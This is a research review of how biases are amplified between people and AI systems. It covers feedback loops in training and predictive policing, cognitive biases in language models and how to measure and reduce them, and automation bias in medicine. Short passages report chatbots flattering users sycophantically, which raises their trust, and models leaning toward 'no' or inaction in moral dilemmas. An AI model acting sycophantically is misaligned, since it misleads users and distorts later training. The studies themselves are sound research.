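In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53.1% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65.3% of 300 new sets as sad.

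They then varied the labels to find out why the bias had grown:

| Labels used in training | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight excess of "sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

The last row shows the example of the 100 faces in practice. The network answered "sad" every time and agreed with 53% of the labels. Whether the same 3-point bias was amplified depended on how consistent the rest of the labels were, which suggests that noisy human decisions are riskier training data than their average bias indicates.

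Next, 50 new people did the task with the network trained on participants' answers. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the two disagreed, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time. The first answers they gave, before seeing the network's, also shifted toward "sad". They had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone, but did so 56.3% of the time on average with the network, and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

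The researchers ran the same task with other groups of 50 to separate the effect of the network's answers from the effect of calling them AI. Some participants saw answers from people who had studied the first group's responses and who answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. The researchers told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, and others that the people's answers came from an AI system.

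| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "sad" first answers | Answers changed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11.3% |

Both the answers and how they were labelled affected participants. Participants deferred to the same human answers almost three times as often when they thought an AI system had produced them. The network's answers were also more biased than the human ones, so participants had more bias to pick up.

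Groups of people can also amplify a bias without AI. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) asked people whether a display had more green or more blue dots, and paid them extra for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. People working alone chose the paid colour 56.2% of the time. Those who first saw the judgments of eight earlier participants with the same incentive chose it 61.8% of the time, though they also became more accurate. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw one person's answer at a time, so their comparison shows that an AI system had more influence than a single human partner, but doesn't show whether it had more influence than a crowd.

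In their second experiment, the researchers asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going right, and paired each person in turn with three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and a noisy one made errors of about the same size in both directions. With the biased algorithm, participants' overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The noisy algorithm had no significant effect on either measure. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had equal influence.

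Participants improved, but the algorithm was always right and revealed its answer after each guess, and people tend to improve when they can check their work. Participants also had no detectable bias to begin with, so the experiment shows that an accurate system can reduce error, but not that it can correct an existing bias.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Before and after viewing these pictures, 50 participants chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group of 50 who saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

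This task is closer to everyday life than judging dots, but there is no correct answer to compare the choices with. The second round followed soon after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. Other experiments have tested whether people keep making an AI system's errors after the system is removed. The emotion experiment did not complete the loop. The bias went from people to a network and on to new people, but nobody trained a second network on the shifted answers.

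### Loops across rounds of training

AI systems can learn from data that earlier versions helped produce, as when a hiring model is retrained on data about staff it recommended. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied how far a bias can grow this way. In each round of their setup, developers add *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model to the training data, then train a new model on all of it.

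They proved that, on average over repeated runs, the model's bias can never differ from that of the original human labels by more than

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ

where δ is the most that training can add in a single round. With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels per round, and δ = 0.02, the limit is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. If people label half the images "dog", the model will apply that label to at most 60% of them on average, however many rounds there are.

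The limit exists because new human labels keep reducing the bias in the data, and without them the bias could keep growing. In the long run, four-fifths of the data in this example come from models. If the models' excess bias is *e*, the excess in the data is 0.8*e*, and training adds at most 0.02. The excess therefore cannot grow past the point where *e* = 0.8*e* + 0.02, which gives *e* = 0.10.

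The result depends on uniform faithfulness, which means that the model's bias stays within δ of the bias in its training labels, whatever those labels are. It also requires that δ not grow with the size of the dataset, and that the human labels and the kinds of cases come from an unchanging source. A model that labels cases at random in the right proportions easily meets the faithfulness condition, but the model that labels all 100 faces "sad" does not. Its δ is at least 0.47, so the formula gives a limit of 2.35, which is meaningless for a share that cannot exceed 1.

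Taori and Hashimoto's experiments show that a bias can stay nearly constant or grow when models label new training data. In an image dataset where half the pictures were of dogs, the share that the model labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 points over about 90 rounds, even though models supplied 80% of the new labels. The models also became more accurate as the dataset grew. But with the photographs of activities that Zhao and colleagues had used, the first model already exaggerated the imbalance in the data. For activities associated with women, 70% of the people in the data were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, that share had risen to 97%. The share labelled as men also rose for activities associated with men.

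The assumption about human labels is the least realistic part for assisted decisions. The recruiter or doctor who supplies a "human" label has often just seen the model's recommendation. If people's judgments shift as they did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the labels meant to correct the system will drift with it, and the proof will no longer apply.

### Predictive policing: models and observations

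The best-known example of a loop is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police find and record more crime where they patrol, and the software uses those records to send them back.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, to records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated from a national health survey that drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. This disparity came from the existing records and required no feedback loop. To simulate a loop, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The gap in predicted crime rates between the targeted areas and other areas then kept growing.

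The police records were real, but everything after them was simulated. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Oakland's police turned PredPol down. Critics also objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the argument was not specific to drugs or to PredPol. If police find additional crime where the software sends them, even data that were representative at the start will become unrepresentative.

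Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day, a ball drawn at random decides where the police go. The ball is then put back, along with another of the same colour if they find a crime. Suppose a visit uncovers crime 10% of the time in neighbourhood A and 11% of the time in B. Sending police in proportion to crime would mean 52% of visits go to B, but in the long run the urn sends almost all of them there. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting balls and on chance, so it doesn't show that the rates are the same.

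Crimes reported by residents can greatly weaken the feedback loop, because reports arrive whether or not police are present. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and reports match the true crime rates, the researchers' formula sends about 54% of visits to B, which is still too many but not a runaway loop. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that are mostly discovered through patrols, such as drug possession, and for places where residents' reports are a poor guide to crime. Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some discovered crimes before updating the model, in proportion to police presence. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, 90% of the crimes they discover there are discarded. In their simulations, this brought predictions back to roughly the right proportions.

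Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the algorithm being tested. Officers received a map of 20 target areas each day, and whether it came from the algorithm or a human analyst was decided at random. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as high on algorithm days, but total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower.

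This study provides evidence about real arrests, but it addresses a narrower question than the simulations. The algorithm used burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report, so the feedback loop should have been weak. The baseline was an analyst's maps, which could also have been biased. The researchers compared days overall and did not test whether the algorithm's target areas became more concentrated over the months. The Markup (2021) noted that independent studies were rare because the companies had not released their raw data.

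*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in Science by Cheng and colleagues, who found that leading chatbots commonly flatter users or agree with them too readily. These sycophantic answers made users less willing to take responsibility in a conflict, but also increased their trust in the chatbot and their preference for it. Training the next model on those preferences would feed the bias back into it.

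## Anchoring, framing and other cognitive biases in language models

Most of the models described so far do one job, such as scoring applicants or labelling photographs. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can advise on almost any decision, which people describe to it in their own words. Its advice can then depend on irrelevant details in the description, much as a spin of the wheel of fortune moved people's estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

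### Measuring a bias with paired prompts

Researchers test a language model for cognitive biases by writing two versions of a question that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer, then comparing the replies. They use two versions because a single answer rarely shows whether a model is biased. Wang and Redelmeier (2024) used this method with clinical cases in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*. In one example, GPT-4, which is now several generations old, recommended surgery for lung cancer more often when the case gave the chances of survival than when it gave the equivalent chances of death.

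Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a benchmark (a standard set of tests) covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios. It contains 30,000 pairs of prompts, each with a control and a treatment version. In one anchoring test, the model takes the role of a marketing manager and decides how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, choosing from 11 options between 0% and 100%. The model only chooses the amount in the control version, while in the treatment version it is first asked whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

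Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, asks each version ten times and calculates a score from the answers:

s = k(μT − μC)/(n − 1)

Here μT and μC are the average option numbers in the treatment and control versions, and n is the number of options. The value of k is set to +1 or −1 so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually show.

Suppose a model's control answers average option 5.0, which corresponds to 40% of the budget. After the question about 87%, they average option 6.8, or 58%. With k = 1, the score is (6.8 − 5.0)/10 = 0.18, a shift of 18 percentage points towards the anchor. If the second average were option 3.2, or 22%, the score would be −0.18, a shift of the same size away from the anchor. An average score near zero can mean that a model ignores the irrelevant feature, or that it reacts in opposite directions on different items, so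 researchers also report the scores' absolute values.

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models with a similar score on a different scale. Most biases had positive averages, including anchoring (0.39), framing (0.41) and loss aversion (0.33), the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. As a check, they also scored random answers, which averaged about zero because positive and negative shifts cancelled out. When they ignored the sign, random answers scored 0.54, higher than any real model. A large score without its sign can therefore come from erratic answers as well as from bias.

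### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

Psychologists often attribute these biases to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower thinking can correct. *Reasoning models* generate intermediate text before they answer. If this text acts like slower thinking in people, these models should be less biased than other models, and their bias should shrink as they generate more intermediate text.

Kraishan tested this with 30 items from the benchmark, five for each of six biases. The seven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. Kraishan compared three of the four reasoning models each with a similar non-reasoning model, and the fourth, GPT-5.1, with itself with reasoning switched off. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, and made 12,350 model calls in total.

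The models often used far fewer reasoning tokens than these limits allowed, or exceeded them. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had no option to turn reasoning off, and often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens the models actually used.

The reasoning models were no less biased than the comparison models. Their absolute bias scores were 0.031 higher, a difference that chance could explain (p = .157). No model became reliably less biased as it generated more reasoning. The longest average reasoning for a single item was only about 3,400 tokens, so the experiment did not test the effect of much longer reasoning.

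Kraishan also averaged the signed scores for each bias across all models and settings. The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if the true average were zero, corrected for testing six biases.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | .256 |
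| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing choice) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | .256 |

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. The anchor moved the average answer by about 16 percentage points. Each bias was tested with only five items, so of the five negative averages, only the one for framing is statistically reliable.

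The negative scores are puzzling because Malberg and colleagues found positive averages for framing and loss aversion with the same benchmark. Kraishan mentions differences in the models, the scoring and the number of items as possible explanations. Another suggestion is that companies' efforts to make models give "rational" answers may have overcorrected, producing the opposite bias.

There is also a simpler possibility. In its basic form, the benchmark's own score is

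k(control answer − treatment answer) ÷ the larger of the two answers

while Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer. If the items kept their original values of k, a human-like shift that is positive under one formula would be negative under the other. Kraishan writes that positive scores always mean the human direction, so the analysis may have allowed for this. Even so, someone should check the signs before anyone relies on the reversals. The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is safer, because it ignores the sign.

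Kraishan also added a line to the anchoring items telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the score on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect. With so few items, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057). None of the models is among the newest, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current systems would respond.

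### Inaction and the answer "no"

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of a bias that depends on a question's wording. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Language models tended to answer "no" to both questions, which is contradictory.

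In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), first released in 2024 as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. In the first study, they compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. They also had a stronger omission bias, meaning that when breaking a moral rule would bring greater benefits overall, they usually favoured doing nothing, and did so more often than people.

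A second study, with 474 people, replicated this finding and also showed that most models, unlike the people, were biased towards "no". Both biases appeared again in a third study, which compared the models with 491 people on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

Researchers can separate a model's bias toward answering "no" from its bias toward inaction by asking each question both ways. Suppose a model answers "no" 90% of the time when asked whether to act, and 60% of the time when asked whether to refrain from acting. It then favours inaction 90% of the time with the first wording and 40% with the second, or 65% on average, while it answers "no" 75% of the time on average. A researcher who used only the first wording would report 90% inaction, and would mistake much of the model's preference for "no" for a preference for inaction.

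Haonan Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that the bias towards "no" does not reflect a change in moral judgment. Huang summarises such effects with a formula that can be written as

P = σ((θ ± m)/d)

P is the probability that the model endorses an option, and σ is the logistic function. The model's underlying preference is θ, and m is the shift caused by the form of the question, which may be positive or negative. d controls how decisively a preference turns into an answer. Suppose d is 1, and m is 1 for one form of the question and −1 for the other. A weak preference of θ = 0.5 then gives probabilities of 82% and 38%, so changing the form reverses the advice. A strong preference of θ = 3 gives 98% and 88%, so the model is likely to endorse the option with either form.

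Huang's argument explains what causes the bias but does not solve the practical problem. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually asks only once, and has no way of knowing that a different wording would have produced the opposite answer.

### Where the biases come from

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on examples of good answers and often on people's ratings of its replies.

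Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, name three sources of cognitive bias in language models. The first is pretraining text, which contains the errors of the people who wrote it. The second is fine-tuning on human ratings, which can amplify biases because the raters are biased too. The third is the model's architecture. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the order of information can affect their output whatever the training text contains.

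Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning to find out which stage of training produced the biases in their study. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both omission bias and the bias towards "no". The pretrained version and Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, showed neither. This suggests that the biases come from training a model to be a chatbot, rather than from fine-tuning in general.

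In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached a different conclusion for a wider set of biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of instructions and answers that developers had used to fine-tune them. They trained each model on each set, a method they call *cross-tuning*. Models with the same pretraining should have similar biases if pretraining determines them, while models fine-tuned on the same data should if the fine-tuning data do. The team repeated each combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases in every model.

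Models that shared pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly the models fall into groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

Pretraining therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with different pretraining were, on average, only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. This leaves plenty of variation that neither factor explains, and some biases changed considerably when the researchers changed only the random settings.

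The results are compatible with those of Cheung and colleagues if pretraining makes a model prone to certain biases and fine-tuning brings them out. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the pretrained versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03). After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, the biases of most models kept the direction associated with their pretraining.

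Neither study settles the question for current chatbots. The main cross-tuning experiment used two small, old models and did not include training on human ratings, which Song and colleagues consider an important source of bias. The answer may also differ between biases. For example, a preference for the first option in a list could come from the architecture, while the tendency to say "no" comes from chatbot training.

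### Biased users and earlier grades

People also bring their own biases to a conversation. Because chatbots tend to be sycophantic, a user who reasons badly might get equally bad advice. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether biased reasoning spreads in this way. They measured nine biases in eight models with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message that displayed one of the nine biases. Other language models checked the 24,300 biased messages.

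For the smallest Llama model, the average absolute score was 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 after a neutral message and 0.401 after a biased one. Both kinds of message raised the score, but the biased one raised it less. Biased messages raised scores above the no-message level in six of the eight models, mainly because having any earlier message, even a neutral one, tended to raise them. GPT-4o showed no overall change, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 0.393 to 0.330.

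Users did not pass on their particular bias to the model, since a message that displayed one bias, such as anchoring, did not increase that bias more than others. In the same Llama model, messages that displayed the bias being tested had almost the same effect as messages that displayed a different one (−0.020 and −0.026 compared with a neutral message). Matching messages did not increase bias more than non-matching ones in the other models either.

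The increase is hard to interpret because erratic answers can also raise a score that ignores the sign, so a conversation may have made the models less consistent without making them more biased. The experiment also concerns how users reason, which is different from pressing a model to accept a particular answer. Earlier research that Weerasekara and colleagues cite found that models change their answers when users disagree.

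One model's judgment can also influence another's. Many organisations now use language models to grade the output of other models, and a grader may see the score from an earlier round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the grader saw only the text, the task and the criteria. In another, it was also told that the text was a revision and given the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to just under 4.

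The additional information lowered the grades of seven of the eight models, while those of Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without the additional information and 4.36 with it, but it made little difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the number itself were lowering the grade, a lower number should have lowered it more. On a summarising task, higher earlier scores did lead to higher grades. The researchers say that separating these effects would require a version with an irrelevant number in the same place. They also did not tell the models that the earlier scores were random, and a human grader might reasonably give some weight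 to a colleague's opinion.

A second experiment used 441 marketing messages that people had classified by whether they broke a company's rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. On the other 219 messages, showing GPT-4.1 a false earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A second model that sees the first one's answer is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check. An AI system's recommendation can also anchor people who see it before deciding for themselves.

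### Attempts to reduce the biases

The most direct remedy is to remove the irrelevant information, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend. When they told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier judgments, its accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% with or without the false label. A similar warning did not help on a summarising task, where the earlier score lowered the grade by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for a step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points.

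Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *CogBias*, that the effect of a debiasing instruction depends on the bias. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. On opinion questions, the models chose the first option listed 77 to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% by chance. Debiasing instructions greatly reduced this tendency. For biases of judgment, such as anchoring, the instructions lowered accuracy slightly, by 4.4%.

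The team then tried to change the models' internal calculations. As a language model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers compared the activations for prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with those for prompts that discouraged it, and averaged the difference. They then subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model produced its answer:

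h′ = h − αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the average difference, and α sets the strength of the change. This method, called *activation steering*, reduced the rate of biased answers by 26 to 32%.

These results are weak evidence that the method corrects specific biases. Changes in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on another. Steering may therefore work partly by disturbing the model in a general way. The researchers also chose the best settings from many combinations, using 100 test cases per family, so the reduction could be smaller on new cases.

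As a side effect, Llama lost less than 1 percentage point on average across 25 tests of other abilities, but Qwen lost 19 points when the researchers steered it against judgment biases. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that some biases are useful shortcuts and that developers should judge a bias by how well it works in practice. By that standard, a lower bias score would not justify Qwen's loss of ability. Song and colleagues add that corrected biases often return when the context changes.

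### Wording, familiar tests and imitation

A common objection is that these tests measure reactions to wording and format rather than stable cognitive biases. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about language models' moral judgments cannot be upheld.

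Researchers can partly answer this objection by varying the prompts. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 2.8 million answers that 45 models gave to varied versions of 220 scenarios, which the team had written with psychologists. The answers matched the expected bias in 17.8 to 57.3% of cases. This is good evidence that the patterns extend beyond a few prompts, but the percentages alone do not show how often an unbiased model would give the same answers. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so they reveal less about the open-ended advice people usually seek.

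Models may also have learned the expected responses to the classic experiments, which many books and websites describe. The benchmark's new scenarios reduce this risk, but they follow the classic designs, and the benchmark has been public since 2024. The marketing messages in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues provide better evidence because they are proprietary, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. False labels still reduced the model's accuracy on these messages.

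A model might also repeat a bias because it is imitating people, as researchers sometimes ask it to. Cheung and colleagues asked models either to emulate people's decisions or to give advice, and a model asked to emulate people has not made an error if it correctly predicts a biased person's choice. Imitation is a less convincing explanation for the tendency to answer "no", since the people in the study did not share it. Kraishan's negative scores would be further evidence against imitation if their signs are correct.

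Other evidence suggests that imitation may become more common as models improve. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. This could help in forecasting what customers will choose, but an adviser with the same tendencies as the person asking is less likely to notice when those tendencies lead to a mistake.

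## How people take over an AI system's errors and preferences

A biased recommendation changes a decision only if the reader follows it. People may follow advice too readily or resist it too much, and researchers use three terms to describe these problems.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated recommendations too readily. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

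*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment, despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment.

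Anchoring can look like automation bias because both draw a person's answer towards the system's, but anchoring doesn't require trust in the source. Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw their number come from a wheel of fortune, and it still moved their estimates.

### How far advice moves an estimate

The usual measure for numerical advice is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

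If a doctor first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight given to the advice is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely.

A single experiment can use this measure to separate anchoring, automation bias and algorithm aversion. In an invented example, pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, and their first answers average 40. They all then see the number 60, but the experimenter randomly chooses what to tell each of them about it.

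| What participants hear about the 60 | Average final estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| It is a random number | 42 | 0.1 |
| It is a colleague's estimate | 46 | 0.3 |
| It is an AI system's estimate | 50 | 0.5 |

A random number carries no information, so the weight of 0.1 is pure anchoring. People give the colleague's estimate 0.2 more weight than the random number because they give some credit to advice. They give the AI system's estimate 0.2 more than the colleague's, which is automation bias if the system is no more accurate than the colleague. If the AI group had instead settled on 43, below the colleague group's answer, that would suggest algorithm aversion, as long as the system is at least as accurate as the colleague.

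The weight a person gives to advice doesn't by itself show whether they made a mistake. If the person and the adviser are equally accurate and err independently, the best weight is 0.5. If the adviser's errors are still independent but typically half as large, the best weight is 0.8, so a doctor who moves only halfway towards the advice relies on it too little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. It also cites a study in which general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system had an average weight of about 0.54.

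The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can produce values below 0 or above 1, which researchers often round to the nearest limit. An alternative formula stays between 0 and 1 by dividing the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice, but it doesn't account for the direction of the change. If the doctor moves from 40 to 30 after advice of 60, the original formula gives −0.5, which correctly shows a move away from the advice. The alternative gives 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25, which wrongly suggests that the doctor partly accepted it.

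Kahn and colleagues used a similar design, with a task that had right and wrong answers. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Military education may be the reason, as the researchers suggest, but West Point selects its cadets from people who chose to apply, so they may have differed from the public before they arrived.

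### Correct answers that become wrong

When answers can be marked right or wrong, a common measure of automation bias is how often wrong advice leads people to abandon a correct first answer. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, half of them under time pressure. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's predictions. Wrong advice overturned correct first assessments at a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6 to 11% that earlier studies found in other medical fields.

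The experts nevertheless performed significantly better overall with the system than without it. Both findings can be true because an AI system can correct more errors than it causes. Part of the improvement might come from practice, because everyone worked alone first and then with the system.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also relied more on the AI system when they were short of time. Overall, the system's prediction had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first estimate. More experienced experts relied on it less, and so did those who had been more confident when working alone.

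A rate of 7% can understate how readily people give in to an AI system's errors, because such rates depend heavily on which cases researchers count. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor is right at first in 80 of those 100 but switches to the system's wrong answer in 60 of them. Those 60 are 6% of all cases, but 75% of the cases where the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong.

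In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

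If a real system were wrong in 5% of cases and radiologists' accuracy fell by 60 percentage points in those cases, they would make only 3 more errors per 100 mammograms. This estimate assumes that radiologists would trust a more accurate system to the same degree, but they might trust it more. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

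Both kinds of count can include errors that people would have made without the advice. Someone who judges the same image twice will sometimes give different answers, and a case that misleads an AI system may also mislead a doctor. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), when physicians saw a wrong AI suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In a comparison condition, where the system produced suggestions but showed them to no one, physicians' diagnoses still matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The advice may therefore account for only about 17 of the 57 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant.

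People can also make errors by relying on an AI system too little. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of doctors looking for signs of disease in the oesophagus, the doctors disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A correct suggestion turned a wrong first answer into a right one in only 8%. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct first answer to a wrong one even though the AI system had agreed with it. The researchers attribute such changes to algorithm aversion, but some of them could be random.

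### Errors that remain after the advice stops

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people who use a biased AI system learn its bias and keep it after the system is removed. If people only copied the system's answers, removing it would also remove the bias.

Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease, using a simple rule based on which colour was more common. The simulated AI system gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong advice on the other 10, which all had 40% dark and 60% light cells. None of those 10 appeared in the first 10 trials, so participants had time to start trusting the system.

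In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of the 10 critical samples, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. Most participants could evidently see the right answer, since even with the advice they got nearly 8 of the 10 right on average. But the number of errors varied widely, and people who made more errors rated the AI system as more accurate and helpful.

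The second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 samples without advice. Participants who had worked with the system continued to make its errors on these samples. This is more worrying than copying the system's advice while it is available, because an employer or hospital that withdrew a faulty system might assume that it had solved the problem. But the test came straight after the training phase, and the task was new to everyone. A doctor with years of experience has more knowledge to help them resist a system's errors than a student who learned the rule a few minutes earlier. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), Vicente and Matute then tested whether warnings reduce the effect.

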